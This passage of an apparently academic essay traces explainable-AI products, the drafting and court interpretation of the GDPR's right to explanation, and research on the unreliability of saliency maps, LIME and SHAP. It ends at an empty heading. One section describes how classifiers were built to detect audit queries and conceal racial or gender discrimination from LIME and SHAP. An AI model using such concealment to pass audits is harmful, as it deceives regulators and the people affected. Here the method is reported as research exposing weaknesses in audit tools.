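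Google's What-If Tool, which also came out in September 2018, was free and promised much less. Without writing code, a user can load a trained model and some data, change a detail in one case and see how the prediction changes. A button finds the most similar case in the data that received a different prediction, which is a simple form of counterfactual explanation. Google reported that one of its teams had used the tool to discover that a bug was making a model ignore an entire feature. The tool does not judge the model, so the quality of the inspection depends on what the user thinks to test.

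A paid product followed on 21 November 2019. Google presented it at its Cloud Next event in London, according to Silicon UK's *Google Cloud Next UK*. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) wrote for the company that the new tools help "humans understand how a machine learning model reaches its conclusions". The main component, AI Explanations, produces feature attributions. TechTarget noted that it was still in beta. The technology site DevClass called the output "a far cry from an explanation in layman's terms" and thought that only the data scientists or developers building the model would understand it.

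IBM's dashboards also showed which factors had counted for and against a decision. IBM was selling them to business managers, but a year later a trade journalist thought only specialists could read roughly this kind of output. Neither company's launch settled whether managers could read it, because that would take an experiment with managers.

Microsoft's InterpretML, a free toolkit released in 2019, combined the post-hoc explanation methods LIME and SHAP with an inherently interpretable model called the "explainable boosting machine". This model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few curves for pairs of inputs. Its developers claimed that it was often as accurate as large ensembles of decision trees. If so, users could sometimes avoid post-hoc explanation.

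IBM's research division released AI Explainability 360 in August 2019 with eight methods. Its online demonstration used one credit problem and gave different explanations to a data scientist, a loan officer and a customer. The accompanying paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, included a guide to choosing among the methods. This message differed from the one IBM's sales staff had given the year before.

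### How far the GDPR was the sales argument

FICO, the credit-scoring company, attributed demand for explanation tools to the law, as we would expect of a seller if the law created that demand. Its chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi, wrote *GDPR* (2017), an article that Financier Worldwide published in August 2017, nine months before the regulation applied. He quoted Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and inferred that customers "need to have clear-cut reasons" when a decision goes against them. The passage he quoted gives them the right to human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not contain the word "explanation". The inference was Zoldi's own, and he did not mention that lawyers disagreed about it.

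Zoldi's remedy was explainable AI, and he cited DARPA for the claim that it produces more explainable models while keeping prediction accuracy high. For DARPA this was a goal. Its teams had started work only three months earlier and would not face a formal evaluation until autumn 2018. Zoldi described a research target as existing technology and offered it to financial firms as the way to meet a legal duty. This is the clearest case so far of the shift from promise to requirement that van Lente describes, although Zoldi was a vendor rather than an official.

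Zoldi also recommended LIME without mentioning its limits. He wrote that it changes the data "in infinitesimal ways" to see what moves the score. That description is closer to a saliency map, because LIME switches off whole parts of the input.

Other vendors made less of the regulation. IBM's press release of September 2018 named GDPR compliance as one reason to keep records of a model's accuracy, fairness and origins, but that sentence did not connect the law to explanations of single decisions. TechRadar's *IBM is opening up the secrets of AI* went further, saying the platform would "ensure" that businesses complied with regulations such as the GDPR. Cannings (2019) promoted the explainable AI work of his company, Intelligent Voice, in *Is This The End of "Computer Says No"?* at a 2019 conference run by the chip maker Nvidia, and stated as fact that the GDPR gives people a right to have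 computer-aided decisions explained.

Google hardly used the argument. Frey's launch post does not mention the GDPR, and the four customers she quoted talked about building better or more trusted models, not about a legal duty. But an April 2019 presentation on Google's AI principles, El Fassed (2019), in *AI and Human Rights*, lists "potential legislation: GDPR and beyond" among the things that determine how much explanation a system needs, along with how serious the decision is, how opaque it looks and how much users trust it.

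The regulation was a selling point from 2017, especially to financial firms, but most vendors used it to supplement arguments about trust and bias. This gives some support to the view that the law drove the market for explanation software, but little to the view that it drove the inventions. Ribeiro and colleagues justified LIME with medical diagnosis and terrorism detection, and DARPA justified its work with military need. Sales copy is also weak evidence of why customers bought the software, since sellers will mention any concern that might help make a sale.

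### Sales pages and technical documents

The caution of claims about explanation software varied more with the intended reader than with the company. Even within the LIME paper, the summary describes a method that can faithfully explain "any classifier", while the method's stated limits appear only in the section on method.

In November 2018, ADTmag's *IBM Introducing IBM AI OpenScale* (2018) quoted IBM's claim that the product would "automatically detect and counteract harmful bias". IBM's introduction to the product documentation goes further and describes outcomes "free from harmful bias and drift" (drift is the change that occurs when new data stop resembling the training data). Monitoring software cannot guarantee such outcomes, because it tests only for the kinds of bias, and compares only the groups, that people have chosen. An introduction may not be the place for detailed caveats,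 however, and IBM's researchers had been much more guarded about their own toolkit.

Google's documents fit the expected pattern better. Frey cautioned in the launch post that attributions reflect the patterns a model has found and do not reveal "any fundamental relationships" in the data or the population. For example, if a lender's model adds 20 points to the risk for a low income, this describes the model and does not establish that low earners are worse borrowers. Google released a 27-page white paper at the same time, and AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit* described it as aimed mainly at model developers and data scientists. The Register (2019) quoted the white paper's admission that complex models bring a "loss of debuggability and transparency".

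The most serious warnings are in the product documentation. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, which covers the current version of the service, warns that attributions could "change dramatically" when users adjust settings such as the number of paths the software samples. Choosing a different baseline, the reference case against which the software measures each contribution, may also change both the scores and their meaning. Frey's post did not mention settings or baselines, so an official who read only that announcement would have learned that the scores describe the model rather than the world, but not that they depend on choices made by the company using the software.

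## The GDPR and the "right to explanation"

In 2017 Zoldi told financial firms that customers needed clear-cut reasons, citing an article of the GDPR that does not mention reasons. But European law had required something similar for decades before anyone sold software to provide it.

### Where "the logic involved" came from

France passed its data protection act on 6 January 1978, after a newspaper revealed a plan to link the government's files on citizens. The act prohibited official and private decisions that judged a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. In 1978 that reasoning was usually a set of rules written by a programmer, so an office could answer a request by describing its program.

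The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 followed the French model. It restricted decisions based solely on automated evaluation of such things as creditworthiness or performance at work. For these decisions at least, people had a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". A recital added that this right must not harm trade secrets, but that companies could not cite trade secrets to refuse all information.

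National courts could still read the right narrowly. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a woman who had requested information from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, was entitled to learn which personal data had gone into her score. SCHUFA could keep the formula secret, including how much each fact weighed and which groups it had compared her with.

### How explanation moved from an article to a recital

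An EU regulation has binding articles and, before them, recitals that explain the articles' purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital alone cannot create a duty. Much of the later dispute depended on this difference.

The Commission published its proposal for the GDPR on 25 January 2012. The article on profiling named human intervention as a possible safeguard but did not mention explanation. The Commission also left "logic" out of the article on access to one's own data and mentioned it only in a recital.

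The European Parliament's civil liberties committee voted on a text in October 2013, and the full Parliament adopted it on 12 March 2014. Parliament's version of the profiling article gave people a right to human assessment and to an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. Parliament also added "meaningful information about the logic involved" to the information companies must give people.

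Read literally, Parliament's profiling article required an explanation of a human assessment, not of an algorithm. The person entitled to the explanation would have received it from the employee who had reviewed the case. That employee would have needed to know something about the automated result but would have given their own reasons.

The Council, representing the member states, settled its position in June 2015. Its article listed human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision, while the explanation appeared in a recital. The negotiators kept this arrangement in the final text, agreed in December 2015. Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains only the Council's three safeguards, and Recital 71 adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Parliament's phrase about meaningful information remains in Articles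 13 and 14, which require companies to inform people even if nobody asks, and in Article 15, which lets people request the information.

| Date | Legislation | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Commission proposes the GDPR | |
| October 2013 | Parliament's committee puts an explanation in an article | |
| December 2013 | | Saliency maps |
| March 2014 | Parliament adopts the committee's text | |
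| June 2015 | Council puts the explanation in a recital | |
| July 2015 | | Heatmaps from the Berlin researchers |
| December 2015 | Negotiators agree on the final text | |
| February 2016 | | LIME |
| April 2016 | The institutions adopt and sign the GDPR | |
| May 2017 | | SHAP |

Given these dates, LIME and SHAP could not have influenced the wording. The negotiators finished two months before Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME, leaving only legal and linguistic checks. Parliament's committee wrote its clause even before the saliency map paper, which was about labelling photographs. Older practice may have had some influence. Programmers had worked on explanations for expert systems since the 1970s, and American lenders had long given reasons for refusing credit, so legislators in 2013 had some grounds to think a computer's decision could be explained.

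The dates do not settle how people interpreted the text after April 2016. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is vague enough to cover either a paragraph in a privacy notice or a SHAP chart, and software that could produce such a chart became available in that period.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, popularised the phrase "right to explanation" in a paper they posted in June 2016. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how the input features relate to the predictions, so that a person could find out, for instance, which features mattered most.

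Goodman and Flaxman's account of an explanation is very nearly a description of feature attribution. The GDPR does not mention features, and a lawyer in 1995 would not have described "the logic involved" in those terms. The technical idea of an explanation entered the reading of the law through these two scholars rather than an official. They also told computer scientists that the law was an opportunity to design explainable algorithms, and researchers in the new field cited their paper heavily.

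Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in December 2016 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. The GDPR guaranteed only the general kind, they argued, for these reasons:

- Article 22(3) lists the safeguards and does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does, but is not binding.
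- The drafting history suggests that the omission was deliberate, since Parliament had proposed an explanation in the article and the final text moved it.
- A company must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it collects or obtains the data. No decision exists yet at that point, so the company can only describe the system.
- Article 15 repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which look forward to a decision rather than back at one.

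The last of these was the weakest, because people can make a request under Article 15 after a decision. Wachter and her co-authors answered that identical words should have the same meaning, and pointed to court rulings under the old directive that had limited access, such as the German one on SCHUFA. They accepted that courts might later establish a right to explanation by interpretation. In the meantime, they proposed calling the existing right a "right to be informed".

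Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected in 2017 that explaining a system often can't be separated from explaining its decisions. If a person knows exactly how a system works and what data it used, they can work out why it made its decision. Selbst and Powles concluded that Articles 13 to 15 do give a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They also concluded that "meaningful" should mean useful to the person affected, at a minimum for exercising their rights under the GDPR.

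This objection works well for simple models such as Rudin's five-line scorecard, where a defendant can add up the points. It works much less well for a neural network, because an applicant could learn nothing about the refusal from even a complete list of the weights. So the two sides disagree most where explanation software is supposed to help. Selbst and Powles's point about purpose still holds, because whether an explanation is "general" doesn't matter to an applicant who can't use it to contest the decision.

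Edwards and Veale, who preferred a right to better decisions, were sceptical of the legal right to explanation and of how much people could do with it, but they were relatively hopeful about explanation software. In the paper they posted in May 2017, they saw promise in explanations limited to the region around one person's case, as LIME's are. They also saw promise in methods that, like LIME, learn about a model from outside without taking it apart, since these avoid disclosing trade secrets.

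### Counterfactuals as a legal proposal

In October 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed counterfactual explanations in a paper with the computer scientist Chris Russell. They had earlier argued that the law did not require companies to explain individual decisions, but they now recommended a kind of explanation that companies could give voluntarily. It was meant to help a person understand the decision, contest it and see what to change to get a different result next time.

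A counterfactual reveals little of a company's formula and needs no technical knowledge to understand, so the proposal avoided the two obstacles that had made a binding right difficult. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted companies to offer counterfactuals as good practice, even for decisions outside the narrow terms of Article 22, although they did not read the law as requiring this.

Google's What-If Tool appeared eleven months later. It has a button that finds a similar record, which Google called a "counterfactual". The shared name and idea make influence plausible, but philosophers and statisticians had used the word for decades. The two methods also produce different results. Wachter and her co-authors search for an altered case that may describe nobody in the data, whereas Google's tool finds a real record that may differ from the applicant's in several ways at once. Google built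 the tool for people inspecting models, so a refused applicant would see the result only if the company using it chose to pass it on.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

The Article 29 Working Party, a body made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, published their joint interpretation of Article 22 in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It adopted a draft on 3 October 2017 and a revised version on 6 February 2018. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in May 2018.

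The Article 29 Working Party treated Article 22 as a general prohibition of fully automated decisions with serious effects, subject to exceptions, and not merely as a right to object. Under its guidelines, a company relying on an exception should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. The company need not disclose the whole algorithm, but it must tell people enough to understand the reasons.

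In the Working Party's example, a lender refuses a loan. It tells the applicant the main characteristics it considered, such as the application form, any payment arrears and public records of fraud or insolvency, along with where the information came from and why it is relevant. It also says that it regularly tests its scoring methods, and tells the applicant whom to contact to have the decision reconsidered.

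A lender could write nearly all of this without running the model. Under the example, the lender does not have to say which of these facts counted against the applicant, or by how much, although the Working Party had just asked for enough information to understand the reasons. An applicant with a clean record and a low income could receive the same letter as one with repeated arrears.

The Working Party acknowledged that machine learning can make a decision hard to understand, but wrote in a footnote, "Complexity is no excuse for failing to provide information". This puts the burden on the company without specifying what it should do if nobody there can follow the model. The guidelines do not name LIME, SHAP or any other explanation program, or discuss the danger that a simplified explanation may be wrong, which is the main concern about such programs. For visual and interactive techniques,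 the Working Party referred companies to a paper from the British data protection regulator. The Working Party's suggested safeguards include regular checks for discrimination, tests of whether an algorithm works as intended, and independent audits in which the auditor receives all the necessary information about the system.

So the officials wanted a plain-language explanation for the person affected, and testing for whatever that explanation could not establish. This supports the account that officials asked for something other than a tool's output. At least some of them had read doubts about explanation, since their reading list includes both papers by Wachter and her co-authors and one by Edwards and Veale, who describe a right to an explanation in their title as "probably not the remedy you are looking for".

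The counterfactual paper appeared three days after the Working Party adopted the draft, and its only visible effect on the final version is its inclusion in the reading list. The text never recommends counterfactuals. Its closest example is an insurer's app that compares fictional drivers to show how dangerous driving raises premiums, and the draft already included that example.

The other Wachter paper, which denied that the right exists, seems to have had more effect. The Working Party's final version has a new passage on Article 15, under which a company should provide information about the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". This is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued. The Working Party added that people should receive the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", which is a global explanation. A company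 can produce one by averaging SHAP results over many cases, but a printed scorecard also provides one.

The final text also dropped the draft's provision that companies provide a mathematical explanation as well if experts needed it to verify how the decision-making worked. It recommends clear descriptions instead of complex mathematics and leaves verification to the passages on auditing.

Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, found that the Working Party's draft gave "only partial clarity" on the right to an explanation. They thought the Working Party was more inclined to explore new directions than to settle conflicts between recitals and articles. The final version did not settle the matter either. A company could cite one page to show that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision, and another to show that it owed them no explanation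 of a particular decision.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 7 December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned an applicant who had been refused a loan after a bad score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. On that view, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know the formula. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions in principle, as the Working Party had said.

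Fourteen months later, the Court of Justice of the EU addressed what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency must tell her more, but Vienna's authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had already complied.

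Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. If the court was right, the company gave her an unfaithful explanation in ordinary commercial use, without any explanation software.

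The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It used Recital 71 to support this reading, although the recital could not have created the right alone. The reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's and contradicts the sentence about Article 15 in the Working Party's guidelines. The Court quoted the guidelines on other points but did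 not mention that sentence.

A company does not satisfy the right by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of the operations does not release the company from this duty. The Working Party had made this point in a footnote, and the Court made it binding law.

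As an example, the Court said that for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The judgment does not cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, but the Court of Justice does not cite scholars in its judgments, so the omission does not show whether their work influenced it. Scholars had proposed counterfactual explanations as voluntary good practice in 2017, and providing them had now become one way to comply with the law.

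A company can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse an explanation outright. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law.

### The proposed change to Article 22

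In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 to state that fully automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Several member states also disliked the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) records that the Council's presidency presented a compromise in April 2026 that kept the prohibition. The main remaining change concerns the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Under the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the decision, but it should use the least intrusive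 method when several automated ones are equally effective.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026). Article 22 therefore still stands as the EU adopted it in 2016. The Council's change would affect when companies may automate decisions but would not narrow what they must explain. If companies automated more decisions as a result, more people would be entitled to an explanation. The AI Act contains a separate right to explanation for some high-risk systems.

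### Would a LIME or SHAP output be enough?

The Court has not ruled on the output of any explanation program, so answering the question means applying the Court's words to what the programs produce.

If the lender with the black-box model sent the refused applicant her SHAP chart, with 20 points for a low income and 30 for a past default, the chart alone would probably fail, because she could not read it correctly without knowing how SHAP works. It would still be mathematics, though in a more digestible form. The lender could put it into words: "Your past default counted most against you, and your low income also counted." That sentence is concise, names the data, and is more specific than the letter in the Working Party's example.

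It is harder to say whether a SHAP explanation describes "the procedure and principles actually applied". A lender could argue that SHAP works on the real model and that its shares add up exactly to the model's estimate. The applicant's lawyer could answer that the model never added 30 points for a default. SHAP got that number by averaging over situations that did not occur, and a different reference group would have given a different number. A judge might think this matters little if the order of importance stays the same. The objection would be much stronger if another reference group put income first, because the applicant would not know which reason to contest.

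LIME has the same difficulty and another, which is that it shows only a few features. The Court requires that the applicant learn which of her data the lender used, and she would not if the model used 30 facts and LIME showed six. The lender could list the other 24, but LIME's sum also only approximates the model, so the lender would have to show that the approximation was close enough to count as what it "actually applied".

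A seriously unfaithful explanation would fail the test outright. In Rudin's example, the explanation wrongly lists race as a factor, so the defendant would learn nothing about the data used to decide the case.

Neither program directly answers the question in the Court's example of how different the data would have had to be to change the result. A counterfactual does, but it leaves out some facts, so a careful lender would send a list of the data with it. A counterfactual is also easier to check. A data protection authority with access to the model can enter the altered application and see whether the result changes, whereas to confirm a SHAP share it would first have to accept the lender's choice of reference group.

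## What the tools could not do, and when this was published

Researchers had shown how much the choice of a reference can matter before the Article 29 Working Party revised its guidelines in February 2018. Other weaknesses were found later, so what officials could have known depends on when they were writing. The Working Party could not have read a paper from 2020, but the British data protection regulator could have read one before it published guidance on explaining AI decisions in May 2020, as could the Commission staff who drafted the AI Act proposal of April 2021. Most of this research first appeared as preprints, drafts posted online before a journal or conference accepts them, so officials could often read it months before formal publication.

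### What was public by February 2018

The earliest complaint was that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Lipton argued this in June 2016, noting that researchers still used the word as if it were a technical term. By March 2017 his paper also discussed the GDPR. He wrote that nobody yet knew how an explanation under the new law "could be proven correct and not merely appeasing". He argued that, to help someone contest a decision, an explanation would have to give reasons that the person could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if those reasons were false. He found that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

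Lipton also warned that developers might, deliberately or not, refine their explanations until they were plausible but misleading. He compared this with American college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on how to test an explanation. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application or declared a type of model interpretable and then improved it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". The best evidence would come from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanations. An easier test would give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's answer from its explanation.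 The husky experiment is closer to this second kind of test. The easiest test involves no people and might just count the features in an explanation, which makes sense only if somebody has already shown that people understand shorter explanations better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim said better evaluation was urgently needed because EU law would require explanations by 2018. An official who read their paper to learn what explanation software could do would have found researchers citing that law as a reason to study the question.

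In October 2017, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou) showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see could drastically change a network's saliency map without changing the label the network gave. One network correctly labelled a trailer truck before and after the alteration, but the second map highlighted a cloud above the truck. In the version published in 2019, the researchers tested 512 photographs. Even after random changes to the pixels, not designed to mislead, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most highlighted pixels. The researchers worried about doctors who might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

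Ghorbani and colleagues thought each map correctly measured the network's sensitivity to one exact image, both before and after the alteration. The network itself was unstable. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help the doctor, who wants to know about the tumour rather than one exact arrangement of pixels.

In November, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made a change that had no effect on the model's answers. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then built a copy that received the same images with a constant *m* added to the pixel values. The copy cancelled the shift in its first layer:

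$$w^{\top}(x+m)+(b-w^{\top}m)=w^{\top}x+b$$

Here *x* is the image, *w* the weights of one unit in the network and *b* a constant that the unit adds. The right-hand side is what the original network computes, so the two networks give the same answer for every image. The change is like recording temperatures in kelvin instead of Celsius. Plain saliency maps were the same for both networks, but several methods that divide a score among the pixels gave different maps, including layer-wise relevance propagation, the Berlin method that exposed the horse classifier.

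Some of these methods measure each pixel against a reference image chosen by the user, such as an all-black picture. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that "The choice of reference point determines all subsequent attribution." Most of these researchers worked at Google. The company's launch post for AI Explanations two years later did not mention that the results depend on the reference image.

By February 2018, an official had good reason not to assume that an explanation was correct just because software had produced it. But the experiments used photographs and handwritten digits, while the Working Party was writing about loans and insurance. For explanations of such decisions, the published warnings were mostly general arguments and the two limits that LIME's inventors had named in 2016.

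### A refusal with two different main reasons

SHAP also needs a reference for comparison, usually a group of people. In the example of the refused loan, the lender's model gave the applicant a 70% chance of refusal, and SHAP attributed 30 points to her past default and 20 to her low income. Suppose the model's estimates for different kinds of applicant are as follows.

| Income | No default | Past default |
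|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 70% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% |
| High | 10% | 40% |

When the software leaves out one of the applicant's facts, it substitutes values from the reference group. The earlier shares result if this group consists of middle earners who have never defaulted. With both of her facts left out, the model assesses a middle earner who has never defaulted and returns 20%. It returns 50% with only her low income and 60% with only her default.

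The lender could just as well compare her with high earners who have never defaulted, perhaps because these are the customers it wants. The starting point is then 10%. Her low income alone still gives 50%, but her default alone now gives 40%.

| Order in which the facts arrive | Added by low income | Added by past default |
|---|---|---|
| Income first: 10% → 50% → 70% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Default first: 10% → 40% → 70% | 30 points | 30 points |
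| Average | 35 points | 25 points |

Low income is now the main reason for the refusal, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both sets of shares meet all of SHAP's mathematical conditions, so the lender could honestly report either one. If the default on her record is a clerical error, the second version makes her less likely to look for it.

The problem had been described in print by 2019. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a paper from that year by Merrick and Taly, which treated each explanation as an answer to why the model gave this result rather than the result for the reference. A lender taking this approach could write, "Compared with high earners who have never defaulted, your low income counted most against you." The applicant would then know what the shares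 mean, but the lender would still have chosen the comparison.

### What was public by May 2020

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained to label photographs with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced practically the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one.

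Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers then compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data, and found them strikingly similar. People expect to see the outline of the object highlighted, so a map that only traces it looks convincing.

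Plain saliency maps and GradCAM, which marks broader regions of an image, passed the test because their maps changed when the weights did. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several parts of the network, but a numerical comparison that took account of positive and negative values showed that the match had disappeared almost at once. They concluded that people can't reliably judge the maps by eye. An official who read the paper could have asked a vendor whether its maps change when somebody scrambles the model.

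The doubts soon reached a wider audience. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, a February 2019 paper, lists the reliability of saliency maps as one of its myths.

In November 2019, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, worked with the kinds of records that lenders and courts use. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but must let regulators examine it with LIME or SHAP. The artificial cases that both programs send to a model often look unlike any real person, so they built classifiers that discriminated in real cases but ignored race or gender in artificial ones.

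| Data | Records | What decided the real cases | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Broward County, Florida | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% |
| American communities, by crime rate | 1,994 | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| German credit applicants | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The last two columns give the share of test cases in which an innocuous feature replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation. SHAP was harder to deceive, partly because its shares must add up to the prediction. When the researchers used two innocuous features as cover instead of one, they deceived SHAP in only 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the community cases. The classifiers built to deceive SHAP also discriminated less consistently, agreeing with the original biased rule in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data, compared with 100% for those built to deceive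 LIME.

The experiment shows that a company determined to cheat could still get a clean result from LIME or SHAP, but it is not evidence that any company has done so. A regulator could also have caught these classifiers easily without an explanation, by comparing their decisions for Black and white defendants. The warning came from people who knew the tools well. Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, co-wrote the paper, and Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, gave comments on it.

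SHAP can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Kumar and colleagues explained in February 2020 that software can handle a missing fact in two ways, and both cause problems. If it averages over people who share the applicant's known facts, a fact the model never uses may receive a share of the credit because it tends to accompany one the model does use. If it fills in values regardless of the known facts, the model has to assess combinations that could not occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and its outputs for these imaginary people affect the explanation of a real person's result.

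With the first approach, recording a fact twice changes the result. Suppose the lender's original figures apply, but it now holds the default in two columns that always agree, one from each of two credit agencies. The model's predictions are the same as before. The formulas in the paper by Kumar and colleagues now give these shares:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(30)+\tfrac23(10)\approx 17\qquad \phi_{\text{each default}}=\tfrac13(40)+\tfrac16(20)\approx 17$$

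The default used to be the main reason, with 30 points against 20 for income, but now all three entries are tied at about 17 points. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column is a protected characteristic and the other is a seemingly harmless fact that always matches it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model will produce different figures, depending on which columns the auditors count.

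People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct share. In another of their examples, a person's score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages 0 across the population. Someone with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so SHAP gives *x* a share of +2. This person may well think that increasing *x* would raise the score, but any change in *x* would lower it.

Besides these arguments about the formula, Kumar and colleagues cite evidence about users. A 2019 experiment by Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others studied readable models, and found that people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result should worry anyone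 who expects staff to catch a model's errors, even if the model is readable.

*Interpreting Interpretability*, published by Kaur, Nori and colleagues in April 2020, studied data scientists, the people best placed to understand the tools. The researchers interviewed six about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in American census records from 1994 and watched 11 others look for them. Six of the 11 used the readable models in InterpretML, made by Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked. The other five used SHAP. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, which they could have concluded without any software. Four noticed that somebody had replaced missing ages with 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

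All 11 had a tool, so we can't tell how many of the problems they would have found without one. A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Although Kaur and colleagues gave participants standard tutorials, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or the researchers had shown them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Loan officers and applicants are unlikely to read these charts better than specialists did.

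### From May 2020 to April 2021

Most of the important warnings were therefore public before the British regulator published its guidance, and work over the next eleven months mainly confirmed them. Kumar and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, so their criticism of Shapley values had now passed peer review. In October 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* argued that untested intuition about explanations could mislead researchers, and noted that others had already asked for more rigour.

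| Date | Published warning | Official document |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | LIME's inventors name two limits of their method | |
| June 2016 | "Interpretability" has no agreed meaning (Lipton) | |
| February 2017 | No agreed way to test explanations (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | |
| October 2017 | Invisible changes to a photograph alter its saliency map (Ghorbani and colleagues) | |
| November 2017 | The reference point determines the result (Kindermans and colleagues) | |
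| February 2018 | | Working Party's final guidelines on the GDPR |
| October 2018 | Some maps barely change when the model is scrambled (Adebayo and colleagues) | |
| November 2018 | Post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful and are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions (Rudin) | |
| November 2019 | LIME and SHAP can miss a racist rule (Slack and colleagues) | |
| February 2020 | SHAP's shares depend on how missing and duplicate facts are treated (Kumar and colleagues) | |
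| April 2020 | Data scientists misread and over-trust the tools (Kaur and colleagues) | |
| May 2020 | | British guidance on explaining AI decisions |
| October 2020 | Untested intuition misleads researchers (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*) | |
| April 2021 | | Commission's proposal for the AI Act |

These papers were public, but officials may not have read them, since most were conference papers written for computer scientists. Even so, an official could have understood the main warnings without the mathematics. The summary of *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, for example, states plainly that racist classifiers can receive innocent-looking explanations.

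### Later results and attempted repairs

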